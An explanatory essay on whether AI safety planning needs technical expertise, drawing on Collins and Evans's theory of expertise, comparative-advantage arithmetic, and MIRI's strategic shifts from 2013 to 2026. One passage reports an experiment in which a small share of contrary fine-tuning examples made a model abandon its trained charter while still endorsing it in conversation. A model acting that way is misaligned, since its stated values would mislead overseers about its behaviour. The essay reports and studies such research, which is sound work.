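# Does AI safety planning need deep technical expertise, and who should do it?

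## What the question asks

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because they malfunction or because people misuse them or lose control of them. Much of this work is scientific, with researchers building systems, testing them and trying to make them behave as intended. The work also includes planning, which means deciding who should do what about the risks, and in what order. Planners choose which research to fund, which rules to propose and what to ask of companies and governments.

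Governments seem better at setting up offices than at judging the technology. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries, found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety, evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for matters such as reporting incidents and near misses. An obvious remedy is to have the people who understand AI best do the planning.

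That remedy combines the claim that planning needs deep technical understanding with the claim that the best researchers should supply it, which means taking them off research. A person can accept the first claim and still want the best researchers to stay where they are, if planners can learn enough by study or a less productive researcher knows enough to do the job. Someone could also think that planning needs little technical knowledge but want a famous scientist to do it because ministers will listen. Organisations have had to choose in practice. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned from strategy towards mathematics in 2013.

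### Four kinds of work

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines one proposed method for language models. Before the last rounds of training, developers train the model on many documents describing the principles it should act on, hoping it will apply those principles in situations its training didn't cover.

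The team's test case was a model that picks crews for trading voyages. The team trained it first on 190 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one) describing a charter of rules for picking. It then trained the model on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and plain profit-seeking led to the same pick, so the examples didn't show which motive was behind it. On new cases where the two led to different picks, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the altered model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

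Strategy research works at a greater distance from the machines. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, define it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between research on values, which settles the goal, and research on tactics, which works out how to carry out a plan. For AI, it is the study of which actions would most reduce the risk, given how the technology, companies and governments may develop. An example is Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, who work at MIRI and compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

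- countries build the means to stop dangerous development, and later agree to halt it;
- the United States government races to dominate the technology;
- governments go on regulating lightly, much as they do now;
- states hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

Barnett and Scher rate each course for loss of control, misuse, war and the entrenchment of bad regimes, and prefer the halt.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, as well as the study of those processes. For example, a legislature is doing AI governance when it decides whether companies must register their models with a regulator or only disclose facts about them.

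Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that needs scientists and engineers. It consists of analysis and tools that support governance decisions. For instance, a government that restricts where advanced AI chips may go needs someone to design a way to verify where a given chip is. Reuel and colleagues distinguish this work from safety research because it does not aim to make any AI system safer directly. They add that solving every technical problem they list would still not solve AI governance, and that many of its problems may mainly need non-technical solutions.

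Planning here includes strategy research and policymaking, and it depends on technical work. How much a planner must know therefore varies with the task. A hardware engineer has to design a location check for chips. The person deciding whether a treaty should rely on that check must be able to find out whether it would work and how a determined government might defeat it, and must also know what the other signatories would accept.

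### Does the alignment problem settle the strategy?

A short exchange in January 2018 set out the disagreement. In *Global online debate on the governance of AI*, CarolineJ (2018) invited readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, to join an online consultation. The Future Society, a think tank, was gathering ideas for a white paper to send to the White House, the European Union and others.

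Ben Pace replied that AI strategy without a deep technical understanding of the alignment problem is misguided. In Pace's view, a person's models of that problem, and uncertainties about it, "determine ~90% of the variance in strategy". For example, Pace thought it better to ask whether industry leaders have a "deep security mindset" than whether industry should be allowed to create AI. A security mindset is roughly the habit of looking for ways a system could fail before trusting it. Pace argued that asking about it immediately narrows attention to the few projects whose AI anyone could align at all.

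Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that this was true of most groups. He wrote that people who hold the same view of how hard alignment is still disagree enormously, and that other questions explain more of the variance: what different groups might agree to, how different kinds of conflict unfold, and what happens inside a group that is committed to safety in name only. Kaj Sotala objected that the alignment problem was not really relevant to present-day policy yet, since nobody knew how it should inform policy, whereas the question of whose values to build into machine-learning applications was becoming very relevant.

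Nobody in the exchange offered data, and the 90% is an impression. It also can't have one fixed value, because the share of a disagreement that a belief explains depends on how much the people involved differ in that belief. If everyone in a group thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, their views on alignment explain almost none of their disagreement over strategy. Those views may explain most of it once the group includes engineers who expect alignment to be easy. Pace and Christiano could both have been right about the people they had in mind.

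Barnett and Scher's plan combines both sorts of consideration. They expect AI that greatly surpasses humans to escape human control by default if it arrives soon, and they favour a halt chiefly for that reason. A reader who thought alignment was tractable would lose the main argument for a halt, which is Pace's point. But they also address Christiano's kind of question. They recommend halting only if and when the political will exists, and their research questions include how to win the support of different actors and prevent cheating. They also argue that the capacity to halt is worth building even for people who doubt the alignment worry, because it would help against terrorism and international instability. Sotala's objection is the most dated, since it was about 2018 and by 2025 at least some planners were deriving detailed proposals from a view about alignment.

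Even if Pace was right that views on alignment settle most of strategy, a planner could take those views from alignment researchers without being a researcher. The planner would need to be able to tell which researchers to believe and what their findings imply.

### Following a field without working in it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) describe that ability in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, using their own field as an example. A sociologist studying physicists starts with no expertise in physics. After enough time among them, the sociologist may reach interactional expertise, which is enough to "interact interestingly with participants" and analyse what they do. Contributory expertise is a further level, enough to add to the science itself.

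Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive fallout over the hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater ran on the fells, which was directly relevant to limiting the contamination. They had no scientific qualifications, but Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts, in some respects ahead of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. The scientists only needed to learn to understand the farmers for the two groups' knowledge to be combined; the farmers did not have to learn radiation science.

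Collins and Evans conclude from this case that only one party needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that this party must then take responsibility for combining the two. Applied to AI safety, this means a planner must be able to follow the specialists but need not be one. Alternatively, a researcher can learn enough about government to combine the two fields. If neither happens, a third person who can follow both has to mediate between them.

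The middle answer requires more than it may seem to. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) recount an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise enough that the 4-kilometre instruments needed only their extra length to reach the planned sensitivity. Collins, who is not a physicist, asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which the large instruments would need to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling might introduce new noise, but said it would be only "technical" noise, which took hard work to remove but posed no fundamental problem.

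Few people who had only read about LIGO could have asked that question. Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers, but he had by then spent nearly a decade immersed in the field, and the organisers barred mathematical questions. Collins and Evans accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees, and mention fieldworkers who spend one or two years with a group, but they do not think reading can replace spending time with specialists. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts, and physicists in the field ignored it, which an outsider who only read the literature could not have known.

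The same difficulty arises in alignment research. In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues reported in *Alignment Pretraining* that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's early training cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%, an effect that later training weakened but did not remove. A planner with money to give might well have funded the method because of that result. The September experiment with the trading crews tested a related method and showed that a small number of contrary examples could undo its effect. Nobody would expect a planner to run either experiment, but one who could follow the field would have asked in January what happens when later training pushes in the opposite direction. In September, the same planner would have noticed that Baines and colleagues do not claim to reproduce what the leading companies do, and would not have dismissed the whole approach.

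*On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique of Collins's account, objects that the category puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on an equal footing, and so weakens an idea that a stricter definition might save. The worry applies to planners too, since someone who chats easily with researchers may understand very little. In 2015 Collins and Evans warned against a "lite" version of the idea and proposed checking how long the person has spent in conversation with specialists, which questions would still reveal that the person isn't a specialist, and whether those gaps matter for the job. These checks would certainly exclude parents who claimed, from having watched a child fall ill, to know that a vaccine causes autism.

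Collins and Evans also deny that following a field gives someone the right to decide its disputes. Collins thought his own case against Barish should carry no weight with the project, because Barish was responsible for the instruments and Collins was not. Collins and Evans divide public decisions into a technical phase and a political phase, and most outside viewpoints belong in the political one. In AI safety, the technical phase would cover whether a training method survives contrary examples, and the political phase would cover how large a risk of failure a country should tolerate. Alignment researchers have no more standing than other citizens on the political question.

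Collins and Evans also suggest that managers of large scientific projects, who cannot contribute to every science they coordinate, need "referred expertise". This means they have contributed to a related science and know from that experience what contributing involves. By that standard, the head of a research fund should have done serious research in some field, though not necessarily on alignment.

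### What a researcher's move costs

The best reason to recruit planners from among alignment researchers is that they can normally follow the research already, so they could start planning without first spending years learning. The drawback is that they would stop doing research.

Economists call that loss an opportunity cost, which Henderson defines as the value of the best alternative use of a resource. It can be much larger than the price paid. In Henderson's example, a student pays $4,000 a year in tuition, receives an $8,000 government subsidy and gives up a job worth $20,000. The year costs $32,000 in total, mostly in forgone wages. When a researcher becomes a planner, their salary may hardly change, and the opportunity cost is the experiments that nobody runs as a result.

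Who should move depends on a related idea, comparative advantage. The person with a comparative advantage in a task is the one who gives up least by doing it, and may not be the one who is best at it. Boudreaux, in *Comparative Advantage*, traces the idea to the economist David Ricardo in 1817 and explains it with two people on an island. In a month, Ann can gather 100 bunches of bananas or catch 200 fish, while Bob can gather 50 bunches or catch 50 fish. Ann is better at both, but she gives up two fish for each bunch she gathers and Bob gives up only one, so Bob should gather and Ann should fish.

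An invented example shows how the two ideas apply to planning. Ten researchers produce 100 units of work a year, of which 50 prove useful. The star produces 30 units, another researcher produces 10, the team's average, and the other eight produce 60 between them. If one of the ten stops doing research in order to plan, the team produces less work, so the move is worthwhile only if better direction makes a larger share of the remaining work useful.

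If the average researcher does the planning, 90 units of research remain, so the useful share must rise above 50/90, or about 56%. If the star does it, 70 remain, and the share must rise above 50/70, or about 71%. If an outside planner could raise the share to 58% without taking anyone off research, the team would have 58 useful units, and either researcher would be the better choice only if their planning left the team with more than that.

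| Who becomes the planner | Units of research left | Useful share needed to beat no planner | Useful share needed to beat the outside planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 90 | 56% | 64% |
| Star | 70 | 71% | 83% |

Suppose also that the star would be the best planner of the three and raise the useful share to 75%, while the average researcher would raise it to 60% and the outsider to 58%. Useful output would then be 52.5 units with the star planning, 54 with the average researcher and 58 with the outsider. Any of the three would be better than no planner, but the better the planner, the lower the useful output.

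The most important assumption behind this result is the size of the team. For the move to increase useful output, the useful share must rise above *uT*/(*T* − *m*), where *T* is the total output, *u* the share that is useful at the start and *m* the output of the person who moves. If the same planner directs 100 researchers who produce 1,000 units, half of them useful, the required share falls to 50.5% for the average researcher and 51.5% for the star. Someone who would really set the direction of a whole field should probably move, star or not, but someone who would advise one small group probably should not.

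The starting share matters as well. If 90% of the team's work were useful already, the average researcher's plan would have to make every remaining unit useful merely to break even, and the star could never make up the loss. If only 20% were useful, 22% would be enough for the average researcher and 29% for the star. This fits a claim by Rozendal and colleagues that strategy research is worth most when a field knows its goal but does not yet know how to reach it. (They were also making the case for a new organisation that would do such research.)

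For simplicity, the example assumes that the outsider takes no work away from the team. But if people learn to follow a field by talking with its specialists, the outsider will use some of the specialists' time. In the example, the outsider still does better than the average researcher as long as the briefings take less than about seven units of work from the team.

The arithmetic also rests on the assumptions that the star's work is no more likely to be useful than anyone else's, that the star's presence does not make colleagues more productive, and that nobody fills the star's place. Dropping either of the first two would strengthen the case for leaving the star in research, and dropping the third would weaken it. The planning skill of all three people is treated as known, though even the link between skill at research and skill at strategy is disputed. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability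 at Google DeepMind, has argued that good judgement about research is not sufficient for good judgement about strategy. The arithmetic also leaves out any benefit of planning beyond its effect on research. A planner who helped to write a sound law might have been right to move into planning even if the team's useful output fell.

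## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's changes of course in 2013 and 2024

MIRI has twice had to choose between research and planning, and it chose differently each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which it called the problem of Friendly AI. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people who took the risks of AI seriously. It also ran an annual conference and courses in careful reasoning.

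By April 2013 the institute had passed its conference and courses to other organisations, taken its present name and kept only its research. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) listed two kinds of research besides strategy research: expository research, to explain ideas that insiders already had, and Friendly AI research, to find a way to build an AI that could improve itself and still keep humane values.

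Some of the Friendly AI problems were philosophical and nobody could yet state them clearly, but others were already mathematical. One was how an AI that rewrites itself could prove that its successor's reasoning is trustworthy. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true, so the AI cannot easily justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

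### Mathematics before strategy

After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. Strategy research would get a minority of the research budget, although MIRI thought more good strategy research would be very valuable. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, gave three reasons.

Good strategy research was hard to buy because very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute. Newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly.

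Muehlhauser also thought MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side, and mathematicians were already coming to MIRI's workshops. A four-person workshop in November 2012 had produced a new probabilistic logic, and further workshops would cost only about $5,000 each.

Mathematics also won academic attention more easily than strategy research, which was speculative, crossed several disciplines and rested on assumptions that many academics didn't share. A mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without believing that it mattered to the world. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one MIRI result within hours of MIRI posting it.

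The argument about comparative advantage is weaker than it looks because Yudkowsky's record showed only that he was best at this kind of mathematics. He was also one of the few people who could do strategy, so strategy work stood to lose a great deal without him. Muehlhauser's post did not weigh that loss against the gain to mathematics.

Strategy work continued. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on it, studying how much further progress an AI would get from each improvement it made to itself. By April he was drafting an explanation of the Löbian obstacle for mathematicians. MIRI also expected a good deal of strategy work from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing a book on superintelligence.

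So Muehlhauser agreed that planning takes rare ability, and concluded from this that his organisation should do less of it.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about the institute's plans since 2004. Later in 2013 he discussed the new strategy with Muehlhauser in comments on LessWrong.

Muehlhauser had mentioned that MIRI's strategy meetings quickly turned to arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for more than five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. Wei Dai asked whether this wasn't crazy. Outsiders could not review unwritten arguments, so he doubted that they were a good guide even for MIRI. If Yudkowsky and Shulman would not write them down, he said, others would have to work them out again, or the world would meet superhuman AI with "only two or three people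 having thought deeply" about how to make it go well.

In response to the claim that newcomers could not catch up with the insiders, he argued that they didn't need to. To add to public knowledge, they only had to catch up with what was already public, and MIRI was wrongly discouraging them by suggesting otherwise. He saw his own experience as a counterexample, since he found it fairly easy to write down strategic ideas and readers received them well. Another commenter thought that even write-ups covering 5% of what the insiders knew could help, if they led many more people to examine the arguments. But if the insiders didn't bother to respond, the commenter added, readers could not tell a new idea from one with a well-known refutation.

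Wei Dai saw no compelling argument that attracting academics to Friendly AI mathematics would do as much good as attracting them to strategy, and he did not think that being easier was a reason to prefer it. He even suspected that the mathematics did harm. People MIRI attracted might become interested in making AI more capable, and their papers would attract others who cared only about the technical problems. If MIRI later decided that the work was too dangerous, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

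Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments should be written down, and had been trying to get this done since he arrived in April 2011. Paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not have made them write faster. He had also paid people to interview them and write up the notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself, and he was busy running the organisation. A few others, such as Nick Beckstead at FHI, could have written up the arguments, but they were already doing other valuable work.

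He also pointed out that writing up strategy could take time from the long Harry Potter novel Yudkowsky was writing online. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI, the novel was the most common answer.

Muehlhauser made a partial concession about newcomers. He believed that Wei Dai could reinvent much of what the insiders knew, but wasn't sure that more than a few others could. He had the impression that Yudkowsky, Shulman or Bostrom had already considered most of the ideas in Wei Dai's posts. Readers couldn't check whether this was true, which was Wei Dai's original complaint. Muehlhauser also corrected his April post, in which he had doubted the value of more expository work while complaining that so much analysis remained unwritten. He said his doubts applied only to basic introductions, which about 20 people could write cheaply. He left the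 question of academic attention for a meeting in person.

His other defence was that technical work would improve the strategy. By trying to solve the problems, MIRI would learn how hard they were, what sort of researchers it needed, how much of the work it could hand to outsiders and which parts it should keep secret. He compared MIRI to a new business, which should do some analysis and then start building its product, because building teaches things that analysis can't. He added that philosophers who comment on a science from a distance often do worse than scientists in the field who can think about it at a high level. His example was self-copying nanomachines that devour everything. Working through the physics suggests that they are probably easier to avoid than some other dangers of nanotechnology, though from a distance they look like the greatest one.

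In Collins and Evans's terms, this is an argument that planners need contributory expertise. Wei Dai asked what strategic information the work had produced by then. Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far," and explained that MIRI had not been doing it for long.

The two did agree on an experiment in which Muehlhauser would lower his standards and post quick thoughts on strategy, beginning with whether raising human intelligence would help with Friendly AI, to see whether the posts started a useful debate. He later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, though one reader replied that the post had been useful.

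### What the strategy work cost and taught

According to Muehlhauser's review of 2013 for MIRI, a short analysis for the blog typically took 5 to 25 hours of staff time, and an in-depth one took 10 to 60. MIRI published 14 short ones and 9 in-depth ones that year. At those rates, they took 160 to 890 hours altogether, which is at most about half of one person's working year, so staff time in general was not very scarce. MIRI was short of time from the few people who knew the unwritten arguments.

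Most of this work changed the staff's views only slightly. They struggled to find evidence that would settle any important strategic question without a lot of effort. Muehlhauser thought it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to find evidence twice as likely under one answer to such a question as under another. Evidence of that strength would move someone from 50% confidence in an answer to about 67%.

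He concluded that explaining finished strategy research was usually worth more per hour than doing new research, because MIRI and FHI had an unusually large backlog of it. This was close to Wei Dai's complaint. Some of the backlog was reaching the public through Bostrom's book, since MIRI's staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts. In 2014 Muehlhauser also planned to publish short descriptions of research projects for graduate students, several of whom had been asking which strategy papers they could write.

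MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) nevertheless cut strategy work further. MIRI would finish a few pending projects and leave most of the rest to FHI and others. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus, because the mathematics was progressing on many fronts and AI researchers had begun to ask what technical problems their students could work on.

Those questions bore out his prediction that mathematics would attract academics, but they didn't resolve Wei Dai's doubt that attracting academics to mathematics was worth as much as attracting them to strategy. According to the same plan, newcomers struggled to contribute at MIRI's mathematical workshops. They needed better tutorials and more time, so MIRI would hold its research workshops mostly for people who had followed the work for years. Newcomers' trouble catching up had been a reason for neglecting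 strategy, but it affected the mathematics too. MIRI responded by planning tutorials in many cities and an overview of the technical problems. A similar effort might have helped newcomers to strategy.

### The reversal

In 2017 MIRI started research projects that involved more engineering, and in 2018 it decided to keep most new results private unless it explicitly chose to release them. This left outsiders in the same position with much of its technical work as Wei Dai had been in with its strategy. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

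Malo Bourgon, who had succeeded Soares as chief executive, announced the new plan in January 2024. MIRI would try to persuade the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and policy and communications would probably have a higher priority than research. Bourgon's main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had gained some hope of persuading people.

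Events in 2023 had contributed to both. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic about how soon dangerous AI might arrive. But Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page online for a week. Leading AI scientists spoke publicly about extinction, and the heads of three major AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. In his written statement, he said that after more than ten years of research MIRI considered alignment surprisingly difficult and nowhere near solved.

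He thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

Someone at MIRI dissented in a note attached to the announcement. The dissenter accepted a short-term push on policy and communications but thought research remained the institute's "greater comparative advantage", a phrase Muehlhauser had also used in 2013. They wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, aimed at governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers in the AI companies.

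Much of the new research programme looked like that. Stewart (2024), a former researcher who had just joined the communications team, announced a technical governance team. It started with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. The team would look for weaknesses in the rules that AI companies set for themselves, design alternative standards, answer government consultations and advise policymakers.

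Meanwhile the Agent Foundations team, which did MIRI's older mathematical research on the basic theory of reasoning and goals in AI systems, left at the end of June. MIRI (2024) said that its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group, before they decided to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the decision, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year, so MIRI's change of plan had begun to reduce research even before the team left.

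Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly welcomed the change, but one strong supporter was concerned that policy and outreach might need quite different skills from those of the staff, many of whom MIRI had presumably recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment. Another asked how confident Bourgon was that an institute for foundational research could make a difference in policy. A third predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research.

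MIRI's own staff had said something similar in 2023, when one of them described direct talks with policymakers as "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications and had helped edit the draft before she joined, accepted that the wording was a mistake. She said that nobody involved had foreseen how readers would take the sentence. An experienced press officer probably would have, but Yudkowsky's decades of thinking about alignment had not prepared him to.

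### Whom MIRI hired

Technical people still ran the institute. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, Bourgon had a master's degree in engineering, and Soares, now the president, had written most of the institute's mathematical agenda. MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart* records that the founder of the governance team had a degree in computer science and had helped to pioneer activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs.

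Other members of the team started in less closely related fields. According to MIRI, Aaron Scher took a degree in psychology in 2022, spent a year learning about AI safety and helping the field to grow, and then did independent alignment research. He managed four research teams in a mentoring programme before he joined in July 2024. David Abecassis designed commercial video games, and then studied competition between the United States and China under Thiergart. A job advertisement for the team, *Technical Governance Researcher*, sets no formal degree requirement but states a preference for people with a strong background in AI safety.

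Scher's route is roughly what Collins and Evans would recommend for a planner. He spent a few years among specialists and did some research, though far less than a leading researcher would. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with Scher as first author. It sets out in detail how countries could halt dangerous AI development and keep the safe applications they already have. According to MIRI, the draft mainly limits the scale of AI training and restricts certain kinds of research. The team published a separate note on where to set the limits, which it expressed as amounts of computation. Setting them requires someone who understands how computing power relates to what a model can do. A treaty also needs people who know how states negotiate and cheat.

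For its communications team, MIRI wanted people who wrote extremely well, argued validly and shared its outlook, but it found few with all three qualities (MIRI, 2024). It thought it might hire good writers and teach them about AI risk once the team was larger, because that seemed easier than teaching great writing to someone who already understood the risk. MIRI also published an account by someone who, until six months earlier, had taught high school English for nineteen years.

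Hiring communicators who learn the subject later is the opposite of turning researchers into planners. The first approach probably works better for explaining a plan than for making one. MIRI still wanted to talk to very technical audiences and hear their criticism, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

Some of the specialists have since left MIRI, which now lists Thiergart as a former research lead who works on AI security at another institute. A former manager of the communications team left early in 2026 to do alignment research with the independent researcher John Wentworth. She said she had always been better suited to mathematical problems than to communications. She found that a few hours of Wentworth's explanations gave her about a week of material to work through, and that he had never properly written down much of what he knew. Writing it up was one of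 her tasks for the year. As in Wei Dai's complaint more than a decade earlier, a newcomer to alignment had to get unwritten knowledge from an expert, though this time the subject was technical.

### What the new MIRI produced

The first year produced little that outsiders could see. In its end-of-2024 update, MIRI projected spending of $5.6 million for the year. A reader complained that the update barely described what MIRI had done and asked why anyone should donate to it rather than to another organisation. A member of the communications team replied that most of the effort had gone into hiring, setting up teams and starting long projects. The governance team had been publishing, however. MIRI reported that by May 2024 the team had answered consultations by two US agencies and the United Nations, and that MIRI had hired a technical writer to make its research easier for its intended readers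 to follow.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) said that several members of Congress had found the book valuable for their thinking. The governance team had also taken part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. Bourgon had testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee, and Scher had spoken to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers about how to verify an agreement on AI.

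According to the appeal, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research in 2026. The research was now largely governance work, with only "a small amount" of alignment research remaining. MIRI's *Team*, a staff list from 2026, still includes Benya Fallenstein, who worked on the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

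Such figures make Yudkowsky's case an unusual test of whether a leading researcher should leave research. MIRI had come to believe that alignment research would almost certainly not succeed soon enough unless governments gave it more time. On that view, a researcher gives up very little by leaving, though anyone more hopeful about alignment would see a much larger loss.

The worry about skills was partly right. Two men known for technical work reached a large public with their bestseller, helped by communications staff MIRI had hired. But in late 2025 Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers were still doing most of the talking to policymakers, and MIRI wanted to hire people with policy experience. MIRI admitted that its governance team had so far mostly asked high-level questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. The team was only beginning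 to work out which laws a politician could propose immediately, where a team with experience in a legislature might have started.

Donors were cautious as well. MIRI sought $6 million and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. When discussing the appeal, MIRI (2025) defended its wish to try various odd projects, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one.

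MIRI's output broadened in 2026. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service on AI and reported that a workshop on technical AI governance at a leading machine-learning conference had accepted six new papers by the governance team. The team also planned a research fellowship and, according to MIRI, wanted 5 to 20 people for it. In January Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in the chambers of Congress, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary. By December MIRI had published a policy statement that Scher wrote and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

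Nearly all of this evidence comes from MIRI. It shows that the institute could produce policy papers and attract attention, but not how much either changed what governments did. No government had agreed to the halt that MIRI wanted. Bourgon estimated that success was always unlikely, so the lack of a halt is weak evidence about whether MIRI had the right staff.

### Whether research changed the plan

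Muehlhauser predicted in 2013 that technical work would teach MIRI about strategy, and in one respect it did. The failure that Soares reported in 2020 led MIRI to scale back its alignment research from the end of that year, and the Senate statement cited what a decade of research had shown.

MIRI's failed research gave it a reason to stop relying on research, but the dates suggest that this was only part of the cause. If failed research had been enough to produce a policy campaign, the campaign could have begun in 2021. Instead, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 regrouping and turned to policy in 2023, after ministers, journalists and the public had started to listen. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement looked so hard to get. He had learned about the change in public opinion from events that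 anyone could follow, and anyone could see GPT-4 too.

It is also unclear how much MIRI could infer about the field from its own failure. A failed programme shows its researchers that their approach did not work, at least for them, but MIRI concluded that the whole field was mostly working on questions that missed the core difficulties. Other people who followed the field closely disagreed. One critic of the communications strategy put the risk of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless the world paused. He complained that MIRI had made no major predictions that later evidence confirmed. Another pointed out that language models had turned out to be surprisingly helpful and to do more or less what people asked, although MIRI had warned early on that this would be hard to achieve. Defenders replied that MIRI had always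 been worried about much more powerful systems, and that one can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it. People with plenty of experience in alignment research took both sides, so such experience did not settle the dispute.

In 2025 Wei Dai reopened the argument, maintaining that there had been good enough reasons to reject MIRI's original plan in 2013 without any evidence about how hard alignment was. Under that plan, MIRI or a small group like it would build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. Dai argued that such a team would have to work fast and in secret, so few people could check its reasoning, and it might easily miss problems that nobody had yet learned to see. He compared the situation with cryptography, where some widely used systems turned out to be insecure years after their security proofs were published, because the proofs rested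 on a false assumption. The whole profession had been able to examine those proofs and had every incentive to attack them. He considered Friendly AI a harder problem, and MIRI's solution would have received far less scrutiny. He also objected that the plan had no acceptable process for deciding how a few people should use so much power.

One commenter, who called his reply about three-quarters sincere, objected that these problems were unavoidable. He argued that a large international project to build superintelligence would also overlook hidden dangers, put a few people in a position to seize power and expose everyone to a risk that most had not accepted. Wei Dai had long favoured first producing many more geniuses, for instance by selecting embryos, but the commenter expected them to speed up dangerous AI along with everything else, as existing geniuses had. Another commenter thought that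 the stakes could justify using a solution that somehow survived comprehensive scrutiny, and that MIRI would not have built the AI without such a solution. Wei Dai replied that that scrutiny would have taken thousands of excellent researchers many years, which a fast, secret project could not have allowed.

His argument counts against building the AI more than against studying the mathematics. MIRI could have published its results without building the AI itself, whether or not anyone else did. Muehlhauser had said in 2013 that a nonprofit was very unlikely to build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built advanced AI, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. Yudkowsky talked more as if MIRI, or something equivalent to it, would build Friendly AI. Whether the research programme looked reasonable or reckless therefore depended on which of them would have made the final decision.

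Wei Dai was also writing after the plan had failed, when it is easy to find reasons why it was bound to. But his position predated the failure. In 2004 he suggested to the institute that it might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other approaches, and MIRI adopted something close to the first half of that advice in 2023. He had not worked on alignment at MIRI when he reached this view, but he was no layman. He had learned from cryptography how often clever people convince themselves that a system is secure, and how many outsiders it takes to find the flaw. This resembles the referred expertise that Collins and Evans want in managers of large scientific projects.

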